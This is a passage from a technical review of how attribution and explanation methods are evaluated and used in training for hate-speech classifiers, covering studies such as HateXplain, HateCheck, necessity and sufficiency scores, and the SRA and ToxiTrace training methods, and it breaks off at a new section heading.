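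This correction cannot help with an implicit post that the classifier confidently misses. If the classifier assigns a 97% probability of being harmless to the bicycle joke and 98% to an empty post, there is no positive difference to divide by. Low comprehensiveness would then not be evidence that a map of the joke was wrong.

Scores from different classifiers are also hard to compare. Carton and colleagues found that in five of six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, even though RoBERTa was generally the most accurate of these models.

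### Unnatural text

Deleting "thieves" from "Ruritanians are thieves" leaves "Ruritanians are", which hardly resembles anything in the classifier's training data. If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause could be the missing accusation or the broken sentence. The sufficiency drop is especially prone to this problem, because measuring it usually means deleting most of the post. Sometimes deletion leaves a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Removing "not" from "Ruritanians are not thieves", for example, turns it into an insult.

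In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) note that evaluations typically delete words or replace them with fixed values. They argue for altered inputs that resemble the model's training data.

Replacing words with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, still produces posts unlike those the classifier was trained on. As Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, the token appears only in BERT's initial training, when the model learns to guess hidden words, and not when researchers later train it to classify posts.

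Another option is to train a new classifier on the highlighted words alone, as Carton and colleagues did with human rationales. This classifier has been trained on shortened texts, but the result shows what it can learn from those words, not what the original classifier used.

### The 2022 misogyny benchmark

The best-known negative result about gradient attributions on hate speech comes from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They trained BERT classifiers on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets and tested each on 1,000 others. The macro-F1 was 0.69 in English and 0.80 in Italian. The English classifier wrongly flagged 49% of harmless tweets, and 93% of the harmless tweets that contained one particular [slur].

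The researchers compared four attribution methods: the plain gradient, IG, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), which hides a word and averages the effect over different versions of the surrounding text. To test faithfulness, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of misogyny changed. In the table below, positive scores mark evidence of misogyny.

| Text | Deleted word | Change in probability | Gradient | IG | SHAP | SOC |
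|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a smart woman" (wrongly flagged) | "woman" | −0.48 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| "Ann is in the kitchen" (wrongly flagged) | "Ann" | −0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| "Ann is in the kitchen" (wrongly flagged) | "kitchen" | −0.24 | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Abusive tweet (correctly flagged) | [slur] | −0.13 | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

SHAP and SOC both attributed the first error to "woman". IG scored the word as evidence against misogyny, although deleting it almost halved the probability. The plain gradient ranked "woman" first, but "smart" was close behind at 0.25. Its scores were positive for every word in every example, so they could not show which words counted against the prediction.

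Attanasio and colleagues concluded that SHAP and SOC were faithful and matched human expectations, while the gradient methods were inconsistent. They also advised against using attention as an explanation, because it varied between layers and between parts of the same layer.

The evidence for this verdict is thin. The benchmark consists of a few worked examples with no average faithfulness scores, and the "human expectations" were the researchers' own. SHAP and SOC also failed some of the deletion tests. The classifier gave one Italian text containing a two-word taboo interjection a misogyny probability of only 0.03. Deleting the first word of the interjection raised the probability by 0.95 and deleting the second raised it by 0.80, so the classifier evidently needed both words to recognise the expression. But SHAP gave the first word −0.69 and the second only −0.01, and SOC gave them −0.56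 and −0.07.

The IG scores for the abusive tweet are also suspicious, because all seven tokens have negative scores although the classifier gave the tweet a misogyny probability of 0.90. This can happen only if the classifier scored the baseline as more misogynous than the tweet, or if the calculation did not satisfy completeness. Either would be a problem with how the researchers applied IG, so the example is weak evidence against the method.

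A few months later, some of the same researchers obtained a better result for the plain gradient. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) used *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, to test a BERT classifier on ten hateful posts from HateXplain. The plain gradient and SHAP had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency drop, and the gradient agreed best with the human rationales. Ten posts are too few to settle the question, but the result contradicts a general verdict against gradients.

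The same paper also shows how an evaluation rule can penalise IG. A sentiment classifier gave "Great movie for a great nap!" a 0.92 probability of being positive, and IG multiplied by the input gave every token a negative score. The library discards tokens with negative scores before it tests an explanation, so none remained. IG therefore had a comprehensiveness of 0.00 and a sufficiency drop of 1.00. Yet its token ranking matched the effects of deleting tokens one at a time better than any other method's ranking did (Kendall's τ of 0.52, against 0.43 for SHAP).

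### Necessity and sufficiency of a single word

Balkır and colleagues give each word two scores, necessity and sufficiency, instead of one. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" is necessary for a perfect classifier to predict hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But the word should not be sufficient for that label, because most sentences about women are harmless. It should therefore have high necessity and low sufficiency, which a single attribution score cannot show.

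Let f be the classifier's label, w the word, and c a text similar to the post. For a post that the classifier labels hateful, the definitions are:

necessity = P(f(c with w replaced) = harmless, given that c contains w and f(c) = hateful)

sufficiency = P(f(c with w inserted) = hateful, given that c lacks w and f(c) = harmless)

To estimate these probabilities, the program makes about 100 altered copies of the post for each word and each measure. In each copy, it masks a random set of words, and a language model fills the gaps. To measure the necessity of "women", the program always includes "women" among the masked words, which might produce "I hate surprises" or "I hate crying". Necessity is roughly the share of these copies that the classifier no longer flags. To measure sufficiency, the program always keeps "women" and replaces other words. Sufficiency is roughly the share of these copies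 that the classifier still flags.

When a copy changes several words, the program divides the credit among them. For necessity, a copy with k replaced words gets weight 1/k, so copies with few changes count most. For sufficiency, a copy of an n-word post gets weight 1/(n − k), so copies that keep few words besides the one being tested count most. To save computation, the program does not check the conditions after "given that", so the results only approximate the formal definitions.

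The results depend on which language model fills the gaps. Balkır and colleagues adapted GPT-2 to fill gaps with one to seven tokens and trained it on 130,430 posts that annotators had labelled neutral. A model trained on all kinds of posts might put an insult before "women". The classifier would then rightly flag the copy, and "women" would appear sufficient because of the insult. BERT worked badly because it kept producing the same few common words. It also often restores the original word, which makes predictable words seem unimportant.

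### Applying the method to HateCheck

For each of three datasets, Balkır and colleagues trained one BERT classifier to detect hate and another to detect abuse more broadly. They tested all six on posts from *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), a collection of 3,728 short posts in 29 categories. Each category tests one ability, such as recognising a threat or a harmless mention of a group. Röttger and colleagues chose the categories by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They wrote the posts, mostly from templates such as "I hate [group]", and five annotators checked each one.

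Balkır and colleagues calculated the scores on 120 explicitly hateful posts about women or Muslims, leaving out any that a classifier had missed. The results for one pair of posts show that the same classifier can treat two groups very differently.

| Post | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These women disgust me so much." | "women" | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| "These women disgust me so much." | "disgust" | 0.96 | 0.37 |
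| "These Muslims disgust me so much." | "Muslims" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "These Muslims disgust me so much." | "disgust" | 0.20 | 0.33 |

For the post about women, the classifier needed both the name of the group and the expression of disgust to predict hate speech. For the post about Muslims, the name was enough, and replacing "disgust" seldom changed the label. Both posts are hateful, so both labels were correct, but the mention of Muslims alone is a bad reason to flag a post.

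### Equal SHAP scores and different errors

If "Muslims" has high sufficiency in hateful posts, the classifier should also flag harmless posts that contain the word. Balkır and colleagues tested this on neutral and positive statements, such as "I love [group]". One of their abuse classifiers was trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and another on a 2018 collection by Founta and colleagues. The two had nearly the same average SHAP score for "Muslims" but very different error rates.

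| Source of the training tweets | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The test has 45 harmless statements about Muslims, so these rates correspond to 35 and 10 errors. A developer who looked only at the SHAP scores would have thought the classifiers were about equally biased. The contexts that SHAP averages over include almost empty posts, which resemble a test of sufficiency, and almost complete posts, which resemble a test of necessity. A word that is more sufficient than necessary can therefore get the same SHAP score as a word that is more necessary than sufficient.

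Across the 12 combinations of classifier and group, sufficiency had the strongest correlation with the rate of wrongly flagged mentions, at 0.95, compared with 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. Twelve results from six classifiers are a small sample, but the result makes sense because the harmless statements test whether a group's name is enough to make a classifier predict hate speech.

Low necessity predicted a different error, which was flagging insults that weren't aimed at a group. Group names were least necessary for the abuse classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets. It flagged 37% of posts that insulted objects, such as one about cauliflower, while the classifier for which group names were most necessary flagged none. The abuse classifier also flagged 72% of insults to individuals. Balkır and colleagues count these as errors too, but an abuse classifier is arguably right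 to flag "I will hurt you".

The study provides limited evidence about slurs and context because it measured the necessity and sufficiency of identity terms rather than slurs, and all the hateful posts were explicit. It also compared the new scores with SHAP and LIME but not with gradient methods. In the constructed model, IG gives the same scores as SHAP and so would hide the same difference, but trained classifiers may behave differently.

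The scores may also depend on the language model that fills the gaps. Balkır and colleagues repeated the experiment with mask tokens in place of new text. No average sufficiency score changed by more than 0.01, but necessity fell for every classifier and both groups, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. This is probably because "I hate" followed by a mask still looks hateful, whereas a language model could complete it as "I hate surprises", which isn't. A necessity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the word.

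### How classifiers responded to slurs in HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues did not compute attributions, but their own results are more directly about slurs. In December 2020 and January 2021 they tested two BERT classifiers, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the percentage of posts each one flagged.

| Test posts | BERT (Davidson data) | BERT (Founta data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
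|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Hateful, with implicit derogation | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless, neutral mention of a group | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |

None of the four classifiers flagged hateful uses of slurs more often than reclaimed uses. This suggests that their predictions depended mostly on the word itself and little on how the writer used it, although the hateful and reclaimed posts do not necessarily contain the same slurs.

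But slurs were often not sufficient. The four classifiers missed between 34% and 59% of hateful posts with a slur, such as "You are just a [slur] to me". The result also depended on the slur, which an average over all slurs would hide. The BERT classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs but none of a fourth.

Three of the four classifiers also flagged implicit derogation more often than hateful slurs, which contradicts the idea that classifiers respond only to slurs. This may be partly because the implicit posts, such as "[group] belong in a zoo", name the group and are much blunter than the bicycle joke. The same BERT classifier flagged 79% of neutral mentions of a group, so it may have reacted just to the group's name. The name can't explain most of Perspective's result, since Perspective flagged 85% of the implicit posts but only 16%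 of the neutral mentions.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It keeps the hateful slurs but drops the reclaimed ones, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Researchers therefore cannot use it to repeat the comparison between the two.

### Running the test on slurs and implicit posts

Measuring a slur's necessity and sufficiency would help to distinguish a shallow classifier from a misleading map.

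| Necessity of the slur | Sufficiency of the slur | Likely behaviour of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | It flags the slur even in a quotation, and passes the same insult without the slur |
| Low | High | It reacts to the slur, but the rest of the post would also be enough, as in post A |
| High | Low | It flags the post only when the slur and its context occur together |
| Low | Low | It bases the decision mainly on other words |

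If the slur scores high on both necessity and sufficiency, an attribution map dominated by it is faithful and the classifier is shallow. The same map is misleading if both scores are low. If only one is high, the map is partly right, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the classifier would still flag the post without the slur.

Results for slurs would need a different interpretation from those for identity terms. "Women" should clearly have low sufficiency, but the right value for a slur is less obvious. Someone who writes "My neighbour is a [slur]" is usually being hateful, even though the other words are neutral. High sufficiency is therefore not necessarily a fault, and researchers would also need to test quoted and reclaimed slurs, as Röttger and colleagues did.

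A slur also both names a group and insults it, so replacing it with an unrelated word removes the reference to the group as well as the insult. In the joke "Another [slur] moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled", a researcher should try both the group's ordinary name, "Ruritanian", and an unrelated word such as "student". If the classifier still flags the version with "Ruritanian" but not the one with "student", the mention of the group was necessary for the prediction, but the insult was not. A language model trained on neutral posts would rarely produce the group's ordinary name as a replacement, so the researcher would have to supply it.

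In implicit posts, a single word may be necessary but not sufficient for the prediction. Suppose a classifier flags the version of the joke that says "Ruritanian", and the researcher replaces "bicycle" in 20 copies. If the classifier stops flagging 15 of them, the necessity of "bicycle" is 0.75. Its sufficiency would probably be close to 0, because the word is harmless in almost any other sentence. An attribution map might shade "bicycle" only faintly, but the high necessity would show that the classifier depended on it.

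However, the researcher would have to read the replacements. "I'm sure my wallet is thrilled" still implies that Ruritanians steal, so a classifier is right to flag it. Counting that copy would make "bicycle" seem less necessary than it is. Replacing the whole second sentence would also help, because the insinuation depends on several words.

Posts that the classifier misses require a different test, because the classifier hasn't labeled them hateful and there is no such label to explain. The researcher can look for a change that makes the classifier flag the post, such as stating the stereotype openly. If the classifier flags "Ruritanians steal bicycles" but not the joke that implies it, it has learned to associate the stereotype with hate but doesn't detect the implied version.

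## Why classifiers rely on slurs, and training methods that change this

When a classifier really depends on one slur, a better attribution method makes the problem easier to see, but fixing it requires changing what the classifier learns. One approach is to use attributions or human rationales during training to penalise the classifier for relying on the wrong words. Such methods have reduced false alarms about identity terms, and some produce attribution maps that match human rationales much better. There is far less evidence that they help classifiers recognise implied insults.

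### How a classifier learns to rely on a few words

Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample contains few examples to learn from. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin et al., 2020) points out that researchers therefore search for posts by keyword or collect them from sites where hate is unusually common. A keyword search fills the dataset with those keywords and misses most implicit hate, which often contains none of them.

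Suppose a training set has 1,000 posts. A hundred contain a slur, and 90 of those are hateful. Of the other 900, only 30 are hateful. A classifier that relies only on the slur gets 960 posts right. To catch the 30 hateful posts it misses, it might have to learn 30 different insinuations from one example each.

Once a classifier has learned to rely on a slur, posts with that slur also teach it little about context. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. For a hateful post, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to "hateful". The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is p − 1, and its magnitude determines how strongly the post changes the classifier. At a logit of 0, the derivative is −0.5. Once the classifier has learned to raise the logit from 0 to 4 for a slur, the derivative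 for a post with that slur is only −0.018, about 28 times smaller in magnitude. From then on, "Those [slur] Ruritanians are thieves" does little to teach the classifier that the accusation matters too. "Ruritanians are thieves" would still teach it that, but a search for slurs doesn't find this post.

Liu and Avci observed that classifiers' reliance on toxic words grows with the amount of training data. They trained a convolutional network on up to 95,692 Wikipedia comments and measured the average Integrated Gradients (IG) score of toxic words. The score for "moron" rose from −0.002 with 1% of the comments to 0.002 with 5% and 0.077 with 10%. The trained networks beat a rule that flags every comment containing a word from a list only when they had enough data, so looking for keywords is a good strategy on these comments.

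Identity terms become evidence of hate in a similar way, because people who attack a group usually name it. This happens even when posts aren't collected by keyword search. Kennedy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a random sample of Gab posts, and it gave high weights to words such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". When they trained BERT on the same sample and ranked words by average attribution, the top 20 contained many slurs, along with "mosques", "jews" and "islam".

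Two stranger entries were "nitrous" and "nihon", a Japanese name for Japan. The tokeniser may be the cause. Eilertsen and colleagues show that BERT splits one slur after its first two letters, and both words start with the same two letters. If BERT splits them there too, they share a fragment with the slur and could pick up some of its weight.

Changing the training data is one possible remedy. Liu and Avci describe earlier work that added harmless text from Wikipedia articles, so that passages with identity terms were no more likely to be toxic than other passages. They say this helped to some extent but was too specific to that dataset, and their own method changes the loss instead.

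### Penalising the IG scores of identity terms

Liu and Avci add a second term to the loss:

L = L_class + λ × Σ (a_i − t_i)²

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, a_i is the IG score of word i for the toxic class, and t_i is the score that the developer wants the word to have. For identity terms, t_i is 0. For all other words, t_i equals the current score, so they add nothing to the loss. The researchers set λ to 1,000,000, so an identity term with a score of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, while wrongly giving "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915 adds about 2.5.

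They compared this method with ordinary training and with replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. They tested all three on Wikipedia comments and on sentences made from templates such as "Being [identity] is wonderful" and "I hate [identity]".

| Training method | F1 on comments | AUC on templates | Gap in false positives between identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
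| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| IG penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The last column is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity's false positive rate and the overall rate. After training with the penalty, the classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.141 and "I am straight" a score of 0.144.

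The penalty nearly eliminated the gap without making the classifier worse on ordinary comments. But it requires a hand-made word list, and Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier will also ignore an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. The penalty also slowed training from one minute to 30, because each update has to differentiate the IG scores, which are made of derivatives. Using 10 IG steps instead of 50 reduced the time to 6 minutes.

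An IG penalty can also remove useful combinations of words. The constructed classifier gives "Ruritanians are thieves" 4 points because the sentence names a group and makes a derogatory claim, and IG attributes 2 of those points to the group name. To reduce that attribution to 0, the classifier would have to stop scoring the combination. It could give all 4 points to "thieves" instead, but then it would also flag "The thieves left by the back door". Liu and Avci's results show no such damage, but they trained their network to detect toxicity. The penalty could do more damage to a hate-speech classifier because hate speech, unlike toxicity, depends on a group being targeted.

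The same loss can also strengthen a classifier's reliance on keywords. When Liu and Avci set the target for toxic words to 1 and trained on 5% of the data, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Accuracy improved considerably with 1% and 5% of the data, but the gain shrank as they used more.

### Penalising words in varied contexts

Kennedy and colleagues used a similar loss for BERT but replaced IG with Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC):

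L = L_class + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the identity terms in the post. φ(w) is the SOC score of the word w, which is the average drop in the hate score when the program hides w in different contexts. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this method lets the classifier keep using an identity term together with its context.

The SOC penalty mostly targets words that raise the score in any context, whereas the plain occlusion penalty also applies to useful combinations of words. In the constructed classifier, if one in ten sampled contexts contains a derogatory claim, hiding "Ruritanians" lowers the logit by 4 in those contexts and by 0 in the rest. The average drop, φ, is therefore 0.4, and its square is 0.16. Plain occlusion hides the word only in the original post, where the logit falls by 4, so the square is 16.

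Kennedy and colleagues counted false alarms in 12,500 New York Times articles containing identity terms, which they assumed were not hateful except in quotations. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiments. The table gives percentages for classifiers trained on Gab posts, with α set to 0.1 for both penalties.

| Training method | F1 on Gab, original | F1 on Gab, repeated | News articles passed, original | News articles passed, repeated |
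|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Plain occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |

In the original experiment, ordinary BERT wrongly flagged 22% of the news articles as hate speech. Deleting the identity terms cut this to 10%, but the classifier then missed more hate speech, because a group's name is evidence of hate when it appears next to an insult. The SOC penalty cut false alarms to 17% without lowering F1. With α set to 1, the penalty cut them to 10%, but F1 fell slightly to 66.7.

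On Gab, the main advantage of the SOC penalty over deletion seems to be higher recall, although Purohit and colleagues concluded that they could not reproduce this central claim. Their precision, recall and F1 were lower than in the original for every training method, but their recall was 10 points higher with the penalty than with deletion, compared with 9 points in the original.

The reverse happened with sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Purohit and colleagues counted that result as reproduced, but the share of news articles that passed fell from 91.9% to 90.9% with the penalty, whereas it rose from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original. They also lacked the time to repeat the SOC runs often, so small differences in either direction may be due to chance.

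The penalty changed which words influenced BERT most, but it did not end the reliance on slurs. In Kennedy and colleagues' ranking, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "islam" by 882, while "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting" rose into the top 20. Their rise suggests that BERT had learned more about dehumanising language, although "stayed" also rose by 5,606 places, which is hard to explain that way. The same [slur] ranked first before and after the penalty, as expected, since the penalty applied only to a list of identity terms.

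Penalising slurs in the same way would be risky because they are usually evidence of hate. Other researchers have tried to teach the classifier which words people consider important, rather than which words to ignore.

### Training towards the words people mark

HateXplain's creators did this through attention. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes when the network updates another token. Explanations usually use the weights for the marker token at the start of the post, from which BERT makes its prediction. Mathew and colleagues converted the human rationales into target weights t_i and added a term that penalises the classifier when its own weights a_i differ from them:

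L = L_class − λ × Σ t_i log a_i

The following results all come from HateXplain and use attention as the explanation. The last two methods are masked rationale prediction, from 2022, and Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which Eilertsen and colleagues introduced in November 2025.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | Token-F1 with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
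| Ordinary BERT | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| HateXplain's attention supervision | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| SRA | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

HateXplain's supervision made BERT classify slightly better, but BERT's attention matched the human rationales less closely. One possible reason, which Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) identify in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, is that hateful and harmless posts can have identical training targets. If annotators marked all ten words of a hateful post, each word gets a target of 0.1, and so does each word of a harmless ten-word post where nobody marked anything. The targets can't be the whole problem, because the same kind of supervision raised a recurrent network's token-F1 from 0.369 to 0.506.

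**Masked rationale prediction** avoids attention targets by adding a training stage. Kim and colleagues first give BERT the post along with labels showing which words annotators marked, but they hide some of the labels. BERT has to predict the hidden ones:

L = −Σ log p(r_m | the post and the visible labels)

The sum covers only the hidden labels r_m. In the bicycle joke, BERT might be given the label showing that annotators marked "thrilled" and have to predict whether they also marked "bicycle". Kim and colleagues then train the same network to classify posts, without any rationales.

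This method gave the best macro-F1 in the table and also reduced bias. On one bias measure, the AUC for separating abusive posts about a group from harmless posts about other subjects, it raised the score from 0.757 to 0.854. Part of that gain probably came from the additional training, because the AUC still reached 0.809 when Kim and colleagues used the first stage to predict hidden words instead of hidden rationales. The rationales helped more clearly in separating harmless posts about a group from abusive posts about others, where the AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.748 with rationales but fell to 0.677 with hidden-word prediction.

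**SRA** trains attention directly again, with a squared error:

L = L_class + α × average of (a_i − r_i)²

Here r_i is 1 for words that pass the majority vote and 0 for all others. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a post has five marked words, the closest possible match is a weight of 0.2 on each. The extra term applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful.

This changed the attention a lot. Eilertsen and colleagues report that token-F1 rose from 0.122 at α = 0 to 0.648 at α = 10. Their starting value is much lower than ordinary BERT's 0.497 in the table, probably because they read the attention from a different layer. Macro-F1 for classification rose only from 0.671 to 0.683, and it stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend across all the values of α they tried, up to 100.

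Eilertsen and colleagues suspect that faulty labels hide some of the benefit. Two researchers reviewed SRA's 597 errors on the test set and judged 335 of them to be labelling problems, such as posts labelled normal that contained insults to a group. Without these posts, macro-F1 rose to 0.796. The higher score is weak evidence for the method, since removing posts that a classifier got wrong will raise any classifier's score.

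**X-MuTeST** combines human rationales with the classifier's own explanations. The first stage trains attention towards the words that people marked. The second stage instead trains it towards the words that an attribution method scores as most important to the classifier. *X-MuTeST* defines this importance as the difference between the output for the whole post and the output for a phrase of one to three words on its own. Taken literally, this formula would give irrelevant words high scores. In post A of the constructed classifier, the whole post has a logit of 6, the slur alone has 2 and "are" alone has −2, so the difference is 4 for the slur but 8 for "are". The study calls the difference a "drop", so the researchers may have removed each phrase from the post instead, which would give sensible scores.

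On English posts, macro-F1 rose from 0.814 with ordinary training to 0.839 with human rationales and 0.851 with the full method. Scores on Telugu and Hindi posts also rose, by about 3 and 2 points in total. These gains are larger than SRA's. The explanations are harder to interpret, because the final version adds words chosen by a separate language model, Llama 3.1. Token-F1 on English rose from 0.393 to 0.513, but some of the highlighted words may be ones Llama added rather than ones the classifier used.

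### Raising the gradients of toxic passages

*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) trains the gradients themselves, whereas attention supervision changes weights inside the network. The paper deals with Chinese text, where the usual tokenisers treat each character as a token. An insult often spans several characters, and ordinary gradient maps tend to highlight only some of them.

They first train a classifier in the usual way and extract the passages with high gradient scores. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrects the boundaries of these passages, which replaces human annotation. In the next stage, the loss compares every toxic character i with every non-toxic character j:

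penalty = max(0, g_j − g_i + 1)

Here g is the L2 norm of the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of the label. If g is 2.0 for a toxic character and 1.5 for a non-toxic one, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero when g is at least 1 higher for the toxic character. A further term raises the gradients of toxic characters and lowers those of other characters within each post. The classifier also learns to match each post with written arguments that the post is toxic or harmless.

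The required lead of 1 may be hard to reach when the classifier is confident, because the gradient of log p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. In post A, 1 − p is about 0.0025, so the norms of the logit's gradients would have to differ by about 400. The classifier can reach the lead by becoming extremely sensitive to the toxic characters or by becoming less confident.

Li and colleagues tested the passages on 2,533 annotated Chinese posts and counted a passage as correct if it overlapped with the annotated one by more than half. Removing one component at a time shows what each contributed.

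| Training method | F1 for toxic passages | Macro-F1 for classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1 | 82.8 |
| Full method | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| Without the gradient terms | 65.2 | 83.4 |
| Without the written arguments | 75.2 | 83.1 |

The gradient terms account for nearly all of the improvement in the maps but only 0.3 points of the improvement in classification. The method also did not consistently help larger models. On the same classification dataset, it raised the macro-F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 81.9 to 82.4 but lowered that of a Llama 3.1 model from 82.2 to 81.9.

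Li and colleagues tested their maps directly on altered posts, which Eilertsen and colleagues did not do for their examples of attention maps. Masking the passages that the trained classifier highlighted lowered its confidence substantially, while masking the same number of random characters raised average confidence from 0.887 to 0.902. The highlighted passages therefore did affect the predictions. Confidence also fell more than it did for an ordinary classifier, but this comparison is less convincing because Li and colleagues' method tends to find more of each toxic passage and so may mask more text.

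The results may not apply to English. Li and colleagues note that in languages with separate words, ordinary training often already concentrates gradients on the important words, though the scores can still be somewhat scattered.

### Do better maps mean better use of context?

In an example from Eilertsen and colleagues, "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", SRA moved attention from the hostile phrase to "hate" and "all". The researchers interpret this as a move from surface features to the words that annotators considered decisive, but the example casts doubt on the idea that agreement with annotators means better use of context.

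Under ordinary training, "you" (0.286), "go" (0.160) and "back" (0.120) had a combined attention weight of 0.566. With SRA, "hate" (0.394) and "all" (0.445) take 0.839, which leaves at most 0.161 for everything else, including the whole hostile phrase. Attention to "all" is defensible, since someone who doesn't hate all immigrants may well hate some, but a reader has to combine "all" with "don't" and "hate" to see that. High attention on "hate" could just as easily come from a classifier that looks for hostile vocabulary.

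A researcher could help settle the question by replacing the post's opening with "Welcome to the neighbourhood" and, in a separate copy, deleting the disclaimer. If the classifier relies on the post's meaning, its confidence that the post is hateful should fall sharply after the first change and hardly at all after the second. Eilertsen and colleagues report the attention weights but not the effect of such changes.

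Another of their examples suggests that attention weights are a poor guide to the decision. In "That's my [slur] right there!", SRA put 0.993 of its attention on the two fragments of the slur and still correctly classified the post as harmless. A reader who saw only the weights would expect the opposite label. SRA probably focuses on the slur because it trains attention only on abusive posts, where annotators often mark slurs, and this pattern carries over to harmless posts.

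Training can also change the attention map without changing much else. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, each with its own weights. The main SRA experiments train one of these 144 heads to match the human rationales, so the others can still rely on the same words as before. Eilertsen and colleagues found that any head in the same layer could learn the task about equally well, and they present this as a sign of robustness. Since macro-F1 also stayed nearly constant, the result could equally mean that the head learned to reproduce the annotations while the classifier kept making decisions in much the same way.

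Gradients are harder to change in isolation, because they depend on the function the whole network computes. If training changes them, the classifier must respond differently to at least some small changes in its input. But greater sensitivity to a marked word doesn't mean the classifier accounts for how the word combines with the rest of the post.

A classifier that relies on keywords can do well on test posts collected with the same keywords, so training on rationales may help even if the score on the original dataset doesn't change. In *ER-Test* (2022), which covered several text classification datasets, training models to match their attributions to human rationales had little effect on test data from the same source but produced large gains on data from other sources. In a sentiment experiment that used gradient times input, marking words for 30 minutes helped about as much as labelling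 new examples for 24 hours. However, 30 minutes was enough to mark only 16 examples, and the results varied a good deal between runs. *ER-Test* also cites a 2022 study by Carton and others in which closer agreement with human rationales did not always improve predictions.

The evidence on implicit hate consists of selected examples. Kim and colleagues claim the best results in a qualitative evaluation of explicit and implicit posts. Eilertsen and colleagues claim that SRA detects subtle hostility better and illustrate this with a Portuguese post saying that foreigners only cause trouble and should go home. Neither group supports its claim with an accuracy figure for implicit posts. *X-MuTeST* and *ToxiTrace* report classification results only for whole test sets.

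Kennedy and colleagues give an example of what their own method could not do. A Gab post said Donald Trump had been criticised for using a vulgar insult about Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then added that he was "simply speaking the truth". To classify the post as hateful, a model has to detect that the second sentence endorses the insult in the first. Reducing the weight of identity terms does not train it to do that.

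## Explanations based on phrases, concepts and written reasons

An attribution map of the Gab post about Trump's insult could shade "simply speaking the truth" in deep red, but the shading would not show that those words endorse the insult. Even accurate word scores have this limit. In the bicycle joke, readers who see a high score for "bicycle" must still infer the accusation of theft. In "My uncle thinks Ruritanians are thieves", high scores for "Ruritanians" and "thieves" don't show whether the classifier connected the two words, or whether it attributed the opinion to the writer or to the uncle.

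Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with at least four other kinds of explanation. The outputs in the table are invented.

| Explanation | What it needs | Possible output for the joke | Relation to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase scores | The classifier's gradients and a grammatical analysis of the post | "my bicycle is thrilled": 0.4 | Calculated from the classifier |
| Concept scores | The classifier's gradients and examples of each concept | Stereotype: 0.3, threat: 0 | Calculated from the classifier, but only for concepts that the researcher chose |
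| Checklist | A language model's answers to fixed questions | Targets a group: yes, threatens harm: no | The answers determine the label, but the reasons for the answers stay hidden |
| Written reason | A language model that writes explanations | "Ruritanians steal bicycles." | Possibly none |

### Scores for phrases

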